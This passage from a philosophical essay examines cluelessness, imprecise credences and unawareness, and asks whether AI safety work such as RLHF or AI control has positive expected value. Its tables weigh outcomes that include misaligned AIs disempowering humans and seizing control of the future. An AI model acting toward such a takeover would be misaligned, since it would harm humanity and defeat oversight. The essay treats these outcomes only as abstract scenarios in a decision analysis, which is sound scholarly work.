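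Mogensen thinks maximality is too plausible to rule out, though he doesn't insist that it is correct. This is partly because it doesn't add preferences that the person's beliefs don't support, and he knows of no rule that is better all things considered. Among the faults he describes is that it can permit an option even when every function in R ranks some alternative above it. Suppose R has two functions, and that A is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, B is worth 0 and 10, and C is worth 4 under both. Maximality permits C because neither A nor B beats it under both functions, even though the first function ranks A above C and the second ranks B above C. Other rules avoid this but have their own drawbacks.

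Greaves worries that maximality makes cluelessness look trivial. The rule permits each option, so the agent may as well pick at random, as if choosing between two identical bales of hay. Someone facing that choice would have no reason to feel the discomfort that donors feel. However, a small improvement to one bale would settle the choice between them, while a small improvement to one of a donor's options may leave both permissible.

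### Why a small improvement changes nothing

If two options are equally good, a small improvement to one makes it better than the other. This isn't true of incomparable options. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) gives the example of Patricia, who must choose between life as an artist and life as a banker. Neither life seems better for her. If they were equally good, adding $1,000 to the banker's salary would make that life better than the artist's, and it plainly doesn't.

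Imprecise expected values work the same way. If a safety project's expected value ranges from −1 to +1, a guaranteed bonus of 0.5 for training a junior researcher shifts the range to −0.5 to +1.5, which leaves the sign unsettled. The project is better than doing nothing under every probability function the evidence allows only if the bonus exceeds the largest expected loss among those functions, which here is 1.

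Patricia's case differs in that her options would be incomparable even if she knew exactly how each life would go. A donor who is clueless about bed nets may think that any two complete histories of the world can be ranked, and be unable to rank the donations only because the evidence doesn't determine the probabilities.

### Bed nets and wishes

Mogensen applies this framework to a choice that effective altruists consider easy, between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation. An average wish costs about $7,500. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation needed between $757 and $3,197 to do as much good as preventing one young child's death. By that estimate, the money for one wish could do as much good as preventing between two and ten such deaths.

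Mogensen argues that for a donor who wants only to do the most good, and who counts everyone equally no matter when they live, possible effects over thousands or millions of years make up almost all of the difference in expected value between the charities, on any reasonable probability function. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that figure, a donation that saves ten lives does harm overall if it also raises the chance of extinction by more than one in a thousand trillion. Bed nets affect population, growth, the environment and the pace of invention, and all of these affect the risk of extinction in ways that nobody can estimate nearly that precisely.

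Studies of the first link disagree. Some find that when fewer children die, births fall enough to offset the additional survivors, and others find that they don't. The later links are even less clear. Mogensen infers that a rational donor's set R should contain at least one probability function that gives the wish the higher expected value. Under maximality, the donor then need not prefer either the bed nets or the wish.

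The argument's weak point is the claim that R must be so wide, which Mogensen says he can't prove. No one has a worked-out theory of which functions a body of evidence allows. One proposal is that credence should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open, but the philosopher James Joyce found a counterexample. If you draw a coin from an urn that holds, for every coin biased towards heads, another with the same bias towards tails, the coin's chance of heads could be almost anything, yet your credence in heads should clearly be exactly 50%. Mogensen therefore appeals to intuition and leaves the burden of proof on those who don't share it. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, and says only that he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum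 post, criticises him for understating the uncertainty himself.

He also discusses efforts to raise awareness of AI's dangers. He sees no good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims, and expects none, so he doubts that an impartial donor must favour them. He does not claim that they are harmful, and if they are incomparable with the alternatives, maximality permits them too.

Maximality does not permit every option just because two of them are incomparable. Suppose a safety project has an expected value between −1 and +1, depending on the probability function, while doing nothing is worth 0 and a third project is worth +0.2 under every function. The safety project is still permissible, but doing nothing is not, because the third project is always better. So even if safety work and inaction are incomparable, another option may still be better than inaction.

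### Must a rational person have one number?

If rational credences are always precise, the expected value of safety work is always positive, negative or zero, whether or not anyone can calculate it with confidence. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) gives the best-known argument for precision. It considers a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and someone whose credence in H runs from 10% to 80%. She knows in advance that she will be offered two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

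Someone with a precise credence p in H values bet A at 15 − 25p dollars and bet B at 25p − 10 dollars. She accepts A if p is below 60% and B if p is above 40%, so she accepts at least one of them whatever p is. But if her credence is imprecise and spans 10% to 80%, each bet on its own has a positive expected value under some of her probability functions and a negative one under others. Maximality therefore permits her to refuse A and then refuse B. She would then have turned down a certain gain of $5, which Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do.

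He considers a stricter rule that would avoid this result by having people bet according to the midpoint of their range, here 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to her. But it is odd for evidence too thin to fix a precise credence to fix a precise price, and the width of her range would no longer affect how she bets.

The most direct reply is to apply maximality to whole plans. These are the expected gains in dollars at the two ends of the range:

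| Plan | Credence in H of 10% | Credence in H of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both bets | +5 | +5 |
| Accept only A | +12.50 | −5 |
| Accept only B | −7.50 | +10 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

Under every function, refusing both bets is worse than accepting both, so maximality forbids refusing both and permits the other three plans. The drawback is that someone who has refused A must accept B, although she would have been free to refuse B if nobody had offered her A. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can choose sensibly over time. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, holds that Elga's argument fails if we understand imprecise credence as a case of vagueness. The argument seems strong against people who judge each bet in isolation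 but weak against those who plan ahead.

Another argument for precision concerns accuracy. Berger and Das start from a result by Miriam Schoenfield, which assumes that we can score any state of belief for its closeness to the truth. Suppose an imprecise credence scores x if H is true and y if H is false. As a precise credence rises from 0 to 1, its score if H is true rises continuously from the minimum to the maximum, so some precise credence also scores x if H is true. If that credence scored higher than y if H is false, it would dominate the imprecise one, because it would be equally accurate in the first case and more accurate in the second. If it scored lower than y, the imprecise one would dominate it. Schoenfield assumes that no sensible scoring system lets one coherent state of belief dominate another, so the two must score the same. Accuracy alone therefore can't require anyone to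 be imprecise about H. Berger and Das extend the result to more complicated questions, and find that some precise states there are guaranteed to be more accurate than many of the imprecise ones that thin evidence seems to permit.

A defender of imprecision can reply that a belief should be accurate and also reflect how much evidence it is based on. Berger and Das assume that only accuracy matters, but their critics still have to explain why someone should prefer a belief that is certain to be less accurate.

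Even if credences must be precise, the evidence might not determine whether to support a safety project. Elga allows that rationality might permit several credences on the same evidence, as long as each is precise. If it does, two equally informed people could rationally give a project that will either succeed or backfire a 51% and a 49% chance of success. Each would get an expected value with a sign, but one should support the project and the other should oppose it. A 2026 forum post that summarises Elga's article under its original title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, dismisses a related argument for cluelessness because it relies on imprecise credences. That answers one formulation of the problem, but Trammell's *Simplifying cluelessness* (2019) gives another that does without imprecise credences, partly because some people seem to find the motivation for them hard to grasp.

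### Trading in a circle

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has defended a related objection to incomparability, the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by her own standards. For example, a funder may be about to back the safety project with its bonus of 0.5, which has an expected value between −0.5 and +1.5. Someone offers her the option of doing nothing instead, which is worth 0. The options are incomparable, so she may accept. She is then offered the same project without the bonus, which is worth between −1 and +1. That is incomparable with doing nothing, so she may accept again. She has now given up 0.5 for no reason, whichever function in her set is used.

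Maximality applied to plans forbids this sequence too, since never trading beats trading twice by 0.5 under every function. But Gustafsson can object that past options are gone, and that a rational choice should depend only on what is still available. A funder who follows her plan must refuse the second trade because of something she turned down earlier. I think most people would call that ordinary consistency, and would think a funder careless if she forgot what she had given up last year. Still, someone with incomparable options has to remember what she turned down, which someone with a complete ranking doesn't need to do.

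### Coins and sealed envelopes

In 2010 Caspar Hare raised a puzzle about adding a small improvement to one of two options whose contents are hidden. In a version with grants, a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes holds the safety project, without its bonus, and which holds a harmless project worth exactly 0. Someone then adds a guaranteed benefit of 0.1 to the left envelope. If R consists of a pessimistic function that values the safety project at −1 and an optimistic function that values it at +1, the left envelope has an expected value of −0.4 under the first and +0.6 under the second, while the right has −0.5 and +0.5. The left is better by 0.1 under both, so maximality requires the donor to take it.

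Yet she knows that, however the coin fell, if she opened the envelopes she would find two incomparable projects and be free to take either. Some philosophers, whom Tarsney and colleagues call deferentialists, conclude that she is free to take either now, since she should defer to what she would think if she knew more. Hare recommends taking the improved option. His view is stronger, because the left envelope offers the same chances as the right one with something added. Stochastic dominance, a principle most decision theorists accept, favours such an option.

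Tarsney and colleagues build a harder case from a weaker principle, Negative Dominance, which holds that one lottery can't be better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any outcome of the other. In their example, a coin flip decides two people's careers. Under the first lottery, it decides which of them becomes an artist and which a banker. Under the second, both become slightly better-off artists on heads, and both become bankers on tails. The second seems better for each person, because it offers the same chance of each career and a slightly better life as an artist. But every outcome of the second is incomparable with every outcome of the first, so by Negative Dominance the second can't be better. They treat this as an argument that the two lives are comparable after all.

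Their argument is about incomparable outcomes, but a clueless donor may think all outcomes are comparable. The same conflict arises if she can't compare the projects. Suppose she has two grants to give. She can give one to each project, or she can toss a coin. If it lands heads, she gives both to the safety project, with an added benefit of 0.2. If it lands tails, she gives both to the harmless project.

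| Use of the two grants | Pessimistic function | Optimistic function |
|---|---|---|
| One to each project | −1 | +1 |
| Coin lands heads | −1.8 | +2.2 |
| Coin lands tails | 0 | 0 |
| Coin not yet tossed | −0.9 | +1.1 |

Under both probability functions, the coin toss is better than splitting the grants, but each outcome of the toss is incomparable with splitting them. Someone who accepts maximality must therefore reject Negative Dominance for projects. Tarsney and colleagues think this is the most natural response for people who regard incomparability as indeterminacy between complete rankings, which is much how a set of probability functions works. People who reject Negative Dominance in this way can't also be deferentialists, but that seems acceptable, since the envelopes case already gave them a reason not to be.

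### Simple and complex by degrees

The discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. One reason to think so is that even helping the old lady sets an example to onlookers and holds up traffic. Each of these could have systematic effects for better or worse, so perhaps no real act has only matching possibilities.

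The natural reply is that a difference of degree can be enough, but this is hard to combine with Bostrom's figures. If an act does 10 units of foreseeable good and its other effects are worth between −1 and +1, its total lies between 9 and 11 and is positive. If it does half a unit of good, the sign is undetermined. Now suppose humanity's future is worth ten thousand trillion lives, as Bostrom's estimate implies. An uncertainty of one in ten thousand trillion about an act's effect on the probability of extinction could then add or subtract a whole life's worth of expected value, which is more than the value of helping one old lady cross the road safely. Greaves's verdict that ordinary kindness is a simple case therefore survives only if credences in matching stories are exactly equal.

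Greaves worries that her conditions for complex cluelessness are met too often. Choosing a degree, having children and giving up caffeine all involve good reasons on both sides and no standard way of weighing them, yet most people just decide. She suggests that either donors who feel paralysed are overreacting or the conditions don't capture what troubles them. One answer is that personal decisions give feedback within a lifetime. Someone who takes the wrong job can notice and leave, but nobody will be able to observe a donation's effects over the next million years and correct them.

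### Does indirect safety work qualify?

RLHF meets the first two of Greaves's conditions. There are specific reasons to expect good indirect effects, chiefly that researchers needed a working basic method before they could study harder problems, and specific reasons to expect bad ones, chiefly that a better product draws money and rivals into AI. These reasons don't come in matching pairs. No one has explained how withholding RLHF would have attracted the investment that ChatGPT did. The closest argument is the overhang argument, that delay leads to a faster rush later, and its strength depends on separate facts about chips, power and public attention.

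It is harder to say whether there is a clear way to weigh the reasons. Suppose everyone agreed that early RLHF research cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and brought powerful AI forward by four weeks. If a year's delay would cut the risk by five points, the research raised the risk by about 0.28 points overall. If a year's delay would add one point, the research lowered the risk by about 0.18. Christiano and Habryka argued mostly about the number of weeks, but the sign here depends on how a week of delay changes the risk, and there is hardly any evidence about that. A large enough benefit would make the sign clear anyway. If the research had cut the risk by 0.5 points instead of 0.1, it would have lowered the risk overall under either assumption.

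When two experts disagree, a person should adopt a range of this kind only if, after hearing both, she has no good reason to reject either view. The disagreement alone does not justify the range, because each expert can hold a precise view and one of them can be wrong. Most people seem to have no good reason to reject either view about the value of an earlier week, though further work on the overhang argument could change that.

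An early exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum applied Greaves's idea to value learning, research on getting AI systems to infer what people want and act on it. One participant argued that publishing such research is a case of complex cluelessness. It might help prevent extinction, but it might also lead people to build AI that pursues human values in full detail. A sign error in the code could make such a system pursue the opposite of what people want, and other AI systems could threaten to harm the things it cares about. Either might cause suffering on a huge scale. The participant doubted that researchers with different values would ever agree on whether the benefit is worth the risk, and feared that the same problem might apply to AI safety as a whole.

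 This participant wanted explicit models, tested across every set of assumptions that a reasonable person might hold, before calling a project good in expectation.

The other main participant, who disclosed a conflict of interest, compared safety research to preparing for an unfamiliar board game. One team studies the rulebook for an hour while the other watches television. The first team gets no feedback on its plans, and some of them may be bad, but it is still more likely to win. The comparison shows that a lack of feedback does not by itself create complex cluelessness, since nobody has a specific reason to expect that reading the rules will hurt. It fits published research less well, because a method that anyone can read is like notes handed to every team, including those with different goals.

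The defender and the critic both accepted that some publications are harmless on any plausible view and useful on some, such as an analysis of what happens when a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI system's memory. Such work fails Greaves's second condition because nobody has a substantial reason to expect it to do harm. They disagreed about how common it is. The defender thought that most technical safety research was like the bit-flip analysis, and suspected that the critic would say almost all of it was like value learning. The critic confirmed that this was the crux. The defender also expected AI governance proposals to be doubtful much more often than technical work.

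## Unawareness: consequences nobody has thought of

The people who disagreed about value learning could name the outcomes they feared, but safety work will also have consequences that nobody has thought of, or that people have thought of only vaguely. This is called unawareness. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published a sequence of four posts about it. He concluded that caring equally about everyone, wherever and whenever they live, can't justify preferring AI safety work to doing nothing, or preferring any action to any other.

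### How unawareness differs from uncertainty

Suppose rescue plan A saves one more life than plan B in good weather, and B saves two more than A in bad weather. If good weather is three times as likely as bad, A saves an average of 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4 more lives than B. We don't know what the weather will be, but we know how the plans compare in either case.

Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety cannot list every possible outcome. Some of the outcomes she can name cover an enormous range of futures. A misaligned AI that takes over might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the reachable universe. Other outcomes have not occurred to her at all. The philosopher Joe Roussos presented this problem at an Oxford workshop in 2021 to longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, and DiGiovanni builds on his paper.

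Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill doubt that unawareness is a special threat to expected value. They argue that people also lack information about outcomes under ordinary uncertainty, and can still make trade-offs in both cases. DiGiovanni replies that people facing ordinary uncertainty can say exactly what they are trading off, as with the rescue plans, but people facing unawareness can't. People often put a rough value on a vague outcome such as "a pleasant holiday", where the holidays that fit the description are worth roughly the same. The futures that fit "misaligned AI takes over" may differ much more in value.

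### Three premises

In June 2026 DiGiovanni restated his argument as three premises and a conclusion, in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*.

The normative premise is that a person can justify preferring A to B by their consequences for everyone only if she in some sense expects that an idealised version of herself, who could weigh every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb that favours A is not enough unless she has reason to think that the rule tends to agree with the idealised judgement.

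According to the conceptual premise, if an agent understands the consequences of options A and B too coarsely, she has no argument for expecting A's idealised value to be higher than, lower than or equal to B's. She should then neither make up an exact expected value nor force herself to make a best guess.

The empirical premise is that, for any two actions, people's grasp of the consequences is that coarse. If so, nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on these grounds. When asked whether all humans are always clueless in this sense, DiGiovanni answered that at present they "probably" are, and that far more evidence and better models might change that.

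The normative premise requires only an expectation about the idealised verdict, not knowledge of it. Someone with exactly as much reason to think the idealised value is +x as −x, for every x, should expect zero. DiGiovanni accepts that safety researchers have real reasons for what they do, and denies only that the balance of all the reasons favours their work.

The argument also doesn't imply that nothing matters. People can still be guided by honesty, compassion or loyalty to particular people, none of which requires adding up consequences over the whole future. DiGiovanni also thinks that what a critic should do depends on which premise she rejects. Someone who rejects the normative premise, because she thinks she need only count the consequences she can weigh, should arguably favour causes that help people soon. Someone who accepts it but insists on best guesses should try to weigh even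 the most far-fetched consequences, because ignoring them would leave out part of what her idealised self would count.

### An interval in place of an average

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaces the single expected value with a set of expected values. A person lists the outcomes she has thought of and adds a catch-all for everything else. She then imagines several more specific versions of each outcome and gives each version a value. She considers many ways of distributing probability among the versions, because she has no good reason to settle on one.

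For example, one probability function might give the paperclip version of an AI takeover a weight of 80% and the version that leaves humans 1% of the universe a weight of 20%, while another function reverses the weights. If the two versions are worth 0 and 1, a takeover is worth 0.2 under the first function and 0.8 under the second. For a strategy s and a set P of probability functions, the result is

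{ sum over versions f of p(f, if s) × value(f), for each p in P }

DiGiovanni calls this set the unawareness-inclusive expected value and often summarises it as the interval from its lowest member to its highest. The interval differs from a margin of error, which surrounds a true figure that more careful thought might reveal. He thinks the evidence here doesn't determine a single figure.

DiGiovanni compares strategies by maximality, so one strategy is better than another only if it is worth more under every function in P, a set that now also reflects doubt about what vague outcomes are worth. Suppose P contains two functions, and one strategy is worth 1 under the first and 3 under the second, while a rival is worth 0 and 2. Their intervals overlap, but the first strategy is better because it is worth more under both functions. A wide interval therefore doesn't establish cluelessness on its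 own, since the functions must also disagree about which strategy is better.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons to expect such disagreement. The first is that people find new considerations by a process they don't understand. Someone who campaigns for the welfare of AI systems might realise that public sympathy for AIs could help a misaligned one take over. How much more she should now expect undiscovered considerations to count against her campaign depends on how she came to think of this one. People who like to act may think more readily of reasons for acting, and cautious people of reasons against it. People's interests, chance conversations and the habits of a small community also affect which considerations they think of.

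The second reason is that dividing the future into finer categories doesn't remove the vagueness. Ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI systems have feelings or whether most people want to control them, produce 1,024 categories. Nobody can assign considered probabilities and values to that many, and each category still contains futures that differ greatly in value.

A strategy's effect on other people's plans can also make it unclear whether the strategy is good or bad overall. Suppose a training programme is worth +0.2 under every function, but it draws one person away from a project worth −1 under a pessimistic function and +1 under an optimistic one. The programme's total value is then +1.2 under the pessimistic function and −0.8 under the optimistic one. Safety organisations that recruit from one another face this problem even if their own work is harmless.

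### A choice of what to work on

DiGiovanni applies the method to someone deciding whether to work on AI control, a branch of AI safety, or live a normal life. He assumes that some set of values will soon gain lasting control of the future, and that her work matters only by changing the chances of each possibility. He describes four outcomes, shown below with changes in probability in percentage points and values in arbitrary units.

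| Outcome | Who shapes the future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue | AIs that have disempowered humans, and then settle space | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | Relatively benevolent humans, who then settle space | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | Relatively malevolent humans, who then settle space | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | Every other possibility | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

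"Other" includes a war that leaves nobody from Earth to settle space. DiGiovanni allows this outcome a high value because another civilisation might settle space instead and do it well. The effect of the work is the change in each outcome's probability multiplied by that outcome's value, summed over the four outcomes.

He then picks six combinations from these ranges, grouped in pairs whose two members differ in one respect. The numbers in each cell are in the order Rogue, Benevolent, Malevolent, Other.

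| What differs within the pair | Changes in probability | Values | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent future is worth a lot | −2, +1, +0.1, +0.9 | 0.7, 2, −0.2, 0 | +0.0058 |
| Benevolent future is worth little | −2, +1, +0.1, +0.9 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.2, 0 | −0.0122 |
| Work makes a rogue takeover less likely | −0.5, +1, +0.5, −1 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| Work makes a rogue takeover more likely | +0.5, +1, +0.5, −2 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | −0.0045 |
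| Prevented takeovers give way to Benevolent | −0.2, +0.2, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| Prevented takeovers mostly give way to Other | −0.2, +0.04, 0, +0.16 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.0003 |

In the first row, the total is −0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058. With the other numbers fixed, the total is positive only if the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue one. Humans have to do that much better than the AIs because only half of the probability taken from Rogue goes to Benevolent, and most of the rest goes to Other, which is worth nothing in this pair.

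DiGiovanni calls this kind of doubt a lack of outcome robustness, meaning that it is unclear whether the change the work aims for would be an improvement. The other two pairs concern implementation robustness, which is whether the work brings about that change without doing comparable harm elsewhere. A familiar explanation for the fourth row is that safety work can speed up AI or make companies complacent.

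The last row is the most troubling for a safety researcher. Her work makes a rogue takeover less likely, as she intended, and a benevolent human future is much better than a rogue one. But only a fifth of the takeovers she prevents are replaced by that future. The rest are replaced by something slightly worse than the takeover, so the total is negative. It would be positive if the benevolent share were more than 37.5%. The total can therefore be negative even for someone without a low opinion of humanity, and a critic who rejects the second row as misanthropic still has to answer the other rows.

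DiGiovanni says that his numbers are "pulled out of thin air", and that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for anything more precise. The case study therefore shows only that the sign is undetermined if ranges like these are justified. He also lets the values vary independently, which probably makes the set too wide. The same facts, such as whether AI systems can suffer, might affect several values together and rule some combinations out. But his conclusion needs only one positive and one negative combination, so a critic has to rule out either every positive combination or every negative one.

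Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which AI risk work saves 0.001 lives or fewer per $100 in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly understates the chance that the work backfires.

### The argument from past reversals

DiGiovanni accepts that unawareness rarely matters in daily life. Nobody can list everything that might follow from eating a sandwich, but people understand food and digestion well, and they have eaten many sandwiches without disaster. He thinks that people who try to improve the whole future, by contrast, don't understand how AI more capable than people, or a civilisation spread across space, would behave. He also argues that they have repeatedly discovered they were wrong about whether their work helped or harmed.

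Greaves and MacAskill themselves give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help distant generations. That person might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by force, and overlooked the benefits of bringing the scientific revolution forward. DiGiovanni adds more recent cases. Early warnings about AI may have helped to found the companies that now race to build it. Advocates who tell people that farmed animals are intelligent may lead them to eat a larger number of smaller animals, which could increase suffering. Technological progress has generally been good for people, but it looks worse if its main effect now is to hasten dangerous AI.

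He also describes how altruists have kept discovering larger stakes. A typical altruist starts with global poverty, then notices that farmed animals outnumber humans, that wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and that future beings may outnumber them all. Each step can change which effects dominate. He infers that more such discoveries will probably follow, and that some would reverse today's judgements.

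A record of new considerations reversing a project's estimated value doesn't by itself make the sign of its expected value undetermined. Suppose the project's value is v, which is positive, and each undiscovered consideration has a probability q of reversing the sign of that value and otherwise leaves it alone. The expected value after one consideration is (1 − 2q)v. If q is 30%, that is 0.4v, and after five such considerations it is 0.4⁵v, or about 1% of v, which is still positive. The sign is undetermined only if the set of probability functions includes some that make a reversal more likely than not. To justify including them, DiGiovanni needs his other claim, that nobody knows how the undiscovered considerations lean.

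In *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), a question-and-answer thread that opened in July, the forum member Ben West asked for the clearest example of a reversal, in which people had been confident of one sign, learned something, and became confident of the other. His own clearest example was rescuing Hitler as a child, but he thought the possibilities there matched, as they do in helping the old lady across the road. The case of AI warnings didn't persuade him, because he guessed that most people involved had always thought the work might do harm.

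DiGiovanni first questioned West's standard, arguing that it is enough if people thought a project good on average, with wide uncertainty, and later thought it bad on average, because this shows that their first verdict depended on what they hadn't yet considered. He then offered replacing beef with smaller animals as the case most likely to meet the standard.

West replied that people had known about these risks for a long time. The writer Brian Tomasik had discussed small animals in 2007. In 2011, Bostrom had coined "attention hazard" for the danger of drawing attention to something harmful, and in 2015 someone told West that a leading AI safety institute did net harm for that reason. On this view, people had made an ordinary mistake about the probability of a known risk. West added that altruists used to talk a great deal about finding new considerations, but now mostly discuss more precise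 versions of what they discussed in 2016.

The history of AI safety work mostly supports West's view. A correspondent warned Musk in January 2016 that giving away AI research might be dangerous, and Hendrycks and Mazeika described the spillover from training on human preferences before ChatGPT came out. People had named the main ways the work might backfire but disagreed about how large the effects would be.

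DiGiovanni answered that many of these are cases of coarse awareness. People knew in outline that the work could backfire, but they gave the risk too little weight because they couldn't picture the specific chain of events. This fits ChatGPT, since few people who worried about spillover in 2017 would have predicted a free chatbot with 100 million users. But his answer makes the historical argument harder to test, because almost any underestimated risk can be redescribed as one that people understood too coarsely. A defender of ordinary expected value would say that such mistakes show that we should give vague risks more weight.

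Another participant thought that examples from a movement this young were beside the point, and that it would be better to look at people who acted a thousand years ago. Alchemists looking for a medicine for eternal life discovered gunpowder, and could hardly have foreseen modern warfare. This is a better example of complete unawareness, though if someone else would have discovered gunpowder later, it is hard to say how much harm the earlier discovery did. West noted that research on the persistence of historical events generally finds weaker effects than one might expect. If effects fade, the distant future counts for less in the comparison.

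### Do unknown effects cancel out?

The most common reply to DiGiovanni is that nobody knows whether the unknown consequences are good or bad overall, so they should count as zero on average. MacAskill has said that the chance of doing harm through strange distant effects cancels out the chance of doing more good than expected, which leaves "the things you actually can estimate".

DiGiovanni objects that not knowing an effect's direction doesn't justify treating its good and bad possibilities as exactly symmetrical. One reason is that each discovery should change a person's view of what remains undiscovered. Suppose a project's known effects add up to +0.5 and someone then discovers a harm of 0.3, leaving +0.2. If she thinks the harm is typical of what she has missed, she might subtract another 0.3 for the unknown effects, giving −0.1. If she thinks worriers find the harms first and the remaining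 surprises will be better, she might add 0.1, giving +0.3. The sign depends on a theory of how people discover effects, and no one has tested such a theory.

Someone who thinks unforeseen effects cancel out can partly answer DiGiovanni's point. Believing that a coin is fair isn't wrong merely because the coin will land on one side. Likewise, a future discovery that breaks the symmetry doesn't show that assuming symmetry is unreasonable now. The point works better against people who, like AI safety researchers, have already made several such discoveries and assume after each one that the remaining unforeseen effects cancel out.

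One commenter welcomed the point about discoveries, writing that if they show which way people's estimates are biased, people can correct for the bias and stop being clueless. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in various directions and that the overall correction is unclear rather than zero.

An essay shortlisted in a 2026 competition for critics of the argument uses a thought experiment to defend the idea that conflicting reasons can cancel out. Alice has two hidden piles of heavy things. She is right-handed, which might favour the right pile, and she reads from left to right, which might favour the left. These reasons aren't symmetrical, yet it seems sensible to expect the piles to balance on average. A commenter replied by adding a wind that blows a little dust from one pile to the other. Anyone who believes that the reasons cancel must now bet on the pile that gained the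 dust. That seems acceptable for the piles, where there is hardly any evidence. It is harder to accept for RLHF, where the reasons on both sides are weighty, so a trivial extra reason ought not to settle the matter.

### What forecasters' records show

Another objection, from Gregory Lewis, is that people forecast difficult geopolitical events better than chance without being able to trace every cause. He thinks judging which actions tend to be better is a similar challenge, so similar guesses should also be better than nothing.

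DiGiovanni accepts that forecasters can convey a lot of information with a precise number, but denies that their record shows much about the distant effects of AI policy. The length of a war depends on familiar kinds of human behaviour, while the long-run effect of an AI law depends on things that have never happened. The forecaster would also need to compare the chance that the law prevents a disaster with the chance that it causes one, and both are very small. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is some evidence for his view, since its worried and sceptical groups barely converged after long debate.

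Prejudice in favour of one's own work would make intuition less informative, but would not on its own make it worse than chance. For that, people relying on intuition must approve harmful projects more often than useful ones. Suppose that 50 of 100 proposed projects would do good and 50 would do harm, and that people relying on intuition approve 30 of the good ones and 40 of the harmful ones. Then only 43% of the approved projects do good. This could happen if projects with striking results attract approval and also do the most to speed up AI. There is no evidence that it does happen, but the history of capability spillover makes it hard to dismiss.

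The shortlisted essay that defends cancelling places dice rolls, geopolitical questions and the far future on one scale, from very predictable to barely predictable. Its author argues that if forecasters' record up to 2025 is some evidence about their skill in 2027, such evidence doesn't drop to nothing at any point on the scale. DiGiovanni can agree with that. He counts the record as weak positive evidence, to be set against possible bias and explicit models like his own, but he objects that nobody can say how to combine them. They disagree about whether weak evidence is always enough to favour one side or can leave the question undetermined, and more forecasting data wouldn't settle that.

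### Would the argument forbid ordinary planning?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that even fairly simple decisions involve the difficulties DiGiovanni describes. He points out that people never have exact models of the consequences and are always unaware of something, yet nobody thinks this leaves them clueless about ordinary plans. So, he argues, it isn't clear why it should leave them clueless about what is good for everyone.

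DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree, but that there is a principled threshold, which is that a comparison fails when its result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Any sensible way of filling in the details of lunch leads to the same verdict on the sandwich, but in his case study, different ways of filling in the details of an AI takeover led to different verdicts.

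The competition essay objects that DiGiovanni can't know this about the sandwich. A person can't measure how much she hasn't thought of, because it lies outside her model, and nobody has checked every way of filling in the details. This seems too strict. Billions of uneventful lunches are good evidence that lunch carries no large unnoticed danger, and there is no such record for attempts to shape the far future. The objection still shows that DiGiovanni depends on informal judgements about where unawareness is severe, and critics may make those judgements differently.

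A researcher who wants to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years understands her task better than someone who wants to improve the next billion years, but much less well than someone making lunch. DiGiovanni thinks unawareness is already severe for near-term AI, because so many unfamiliar things could happen within a few years. In *AMA*, West asked whether people who build the AI safety movement would still face this problem if they had a theory of movements that try to shape transformative technology, and it was as good as twentieth-century economics. DiGiovanni suspected that they would, since a theory that is accurate about near-term results might not be accurate about the far future, though he found it hard to say without a concrete picture of the theory. He agreed that people are probably getting slightly better at such judgements over time.

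### Acting as if the probabilities were precise

Some critics think people should choose a single probability, however uncertain they are, because that leads to better decisions. Lewis says this of people who try to maximise expected value, and Carl Shulman argues that coarser credences lead to worse decisions and predictions. They are right about questions whose answers we eventually learn. For events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% gets an average Brier score of 0.21, while one who says 50% gets 0.25, which is worse.

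DiGiovanni answers that this standard of "better" assumes what is in dispute. Anyone who claims that precise credences do better on average needs a set of decision problems to average over and a weight for each, which amounts to a precise probability distribution. They also have to assume that past problems, whose results people could check, resemble the uncheckable problem of improving the whole future.

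Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a more dramatic version in which someone is forced at gunpoint to name the exact minute when something will happen. Picking a minute feels uncomfortable and demands more precision than anyone has, but he should pick as well as he can. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose is no reason to think one option does more good. This is correct, but the person in Soares's example should still prefer a likely minute to an unlikely one. The analogy is useful only if some probability functions are more credible than others.

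### The competition for critics

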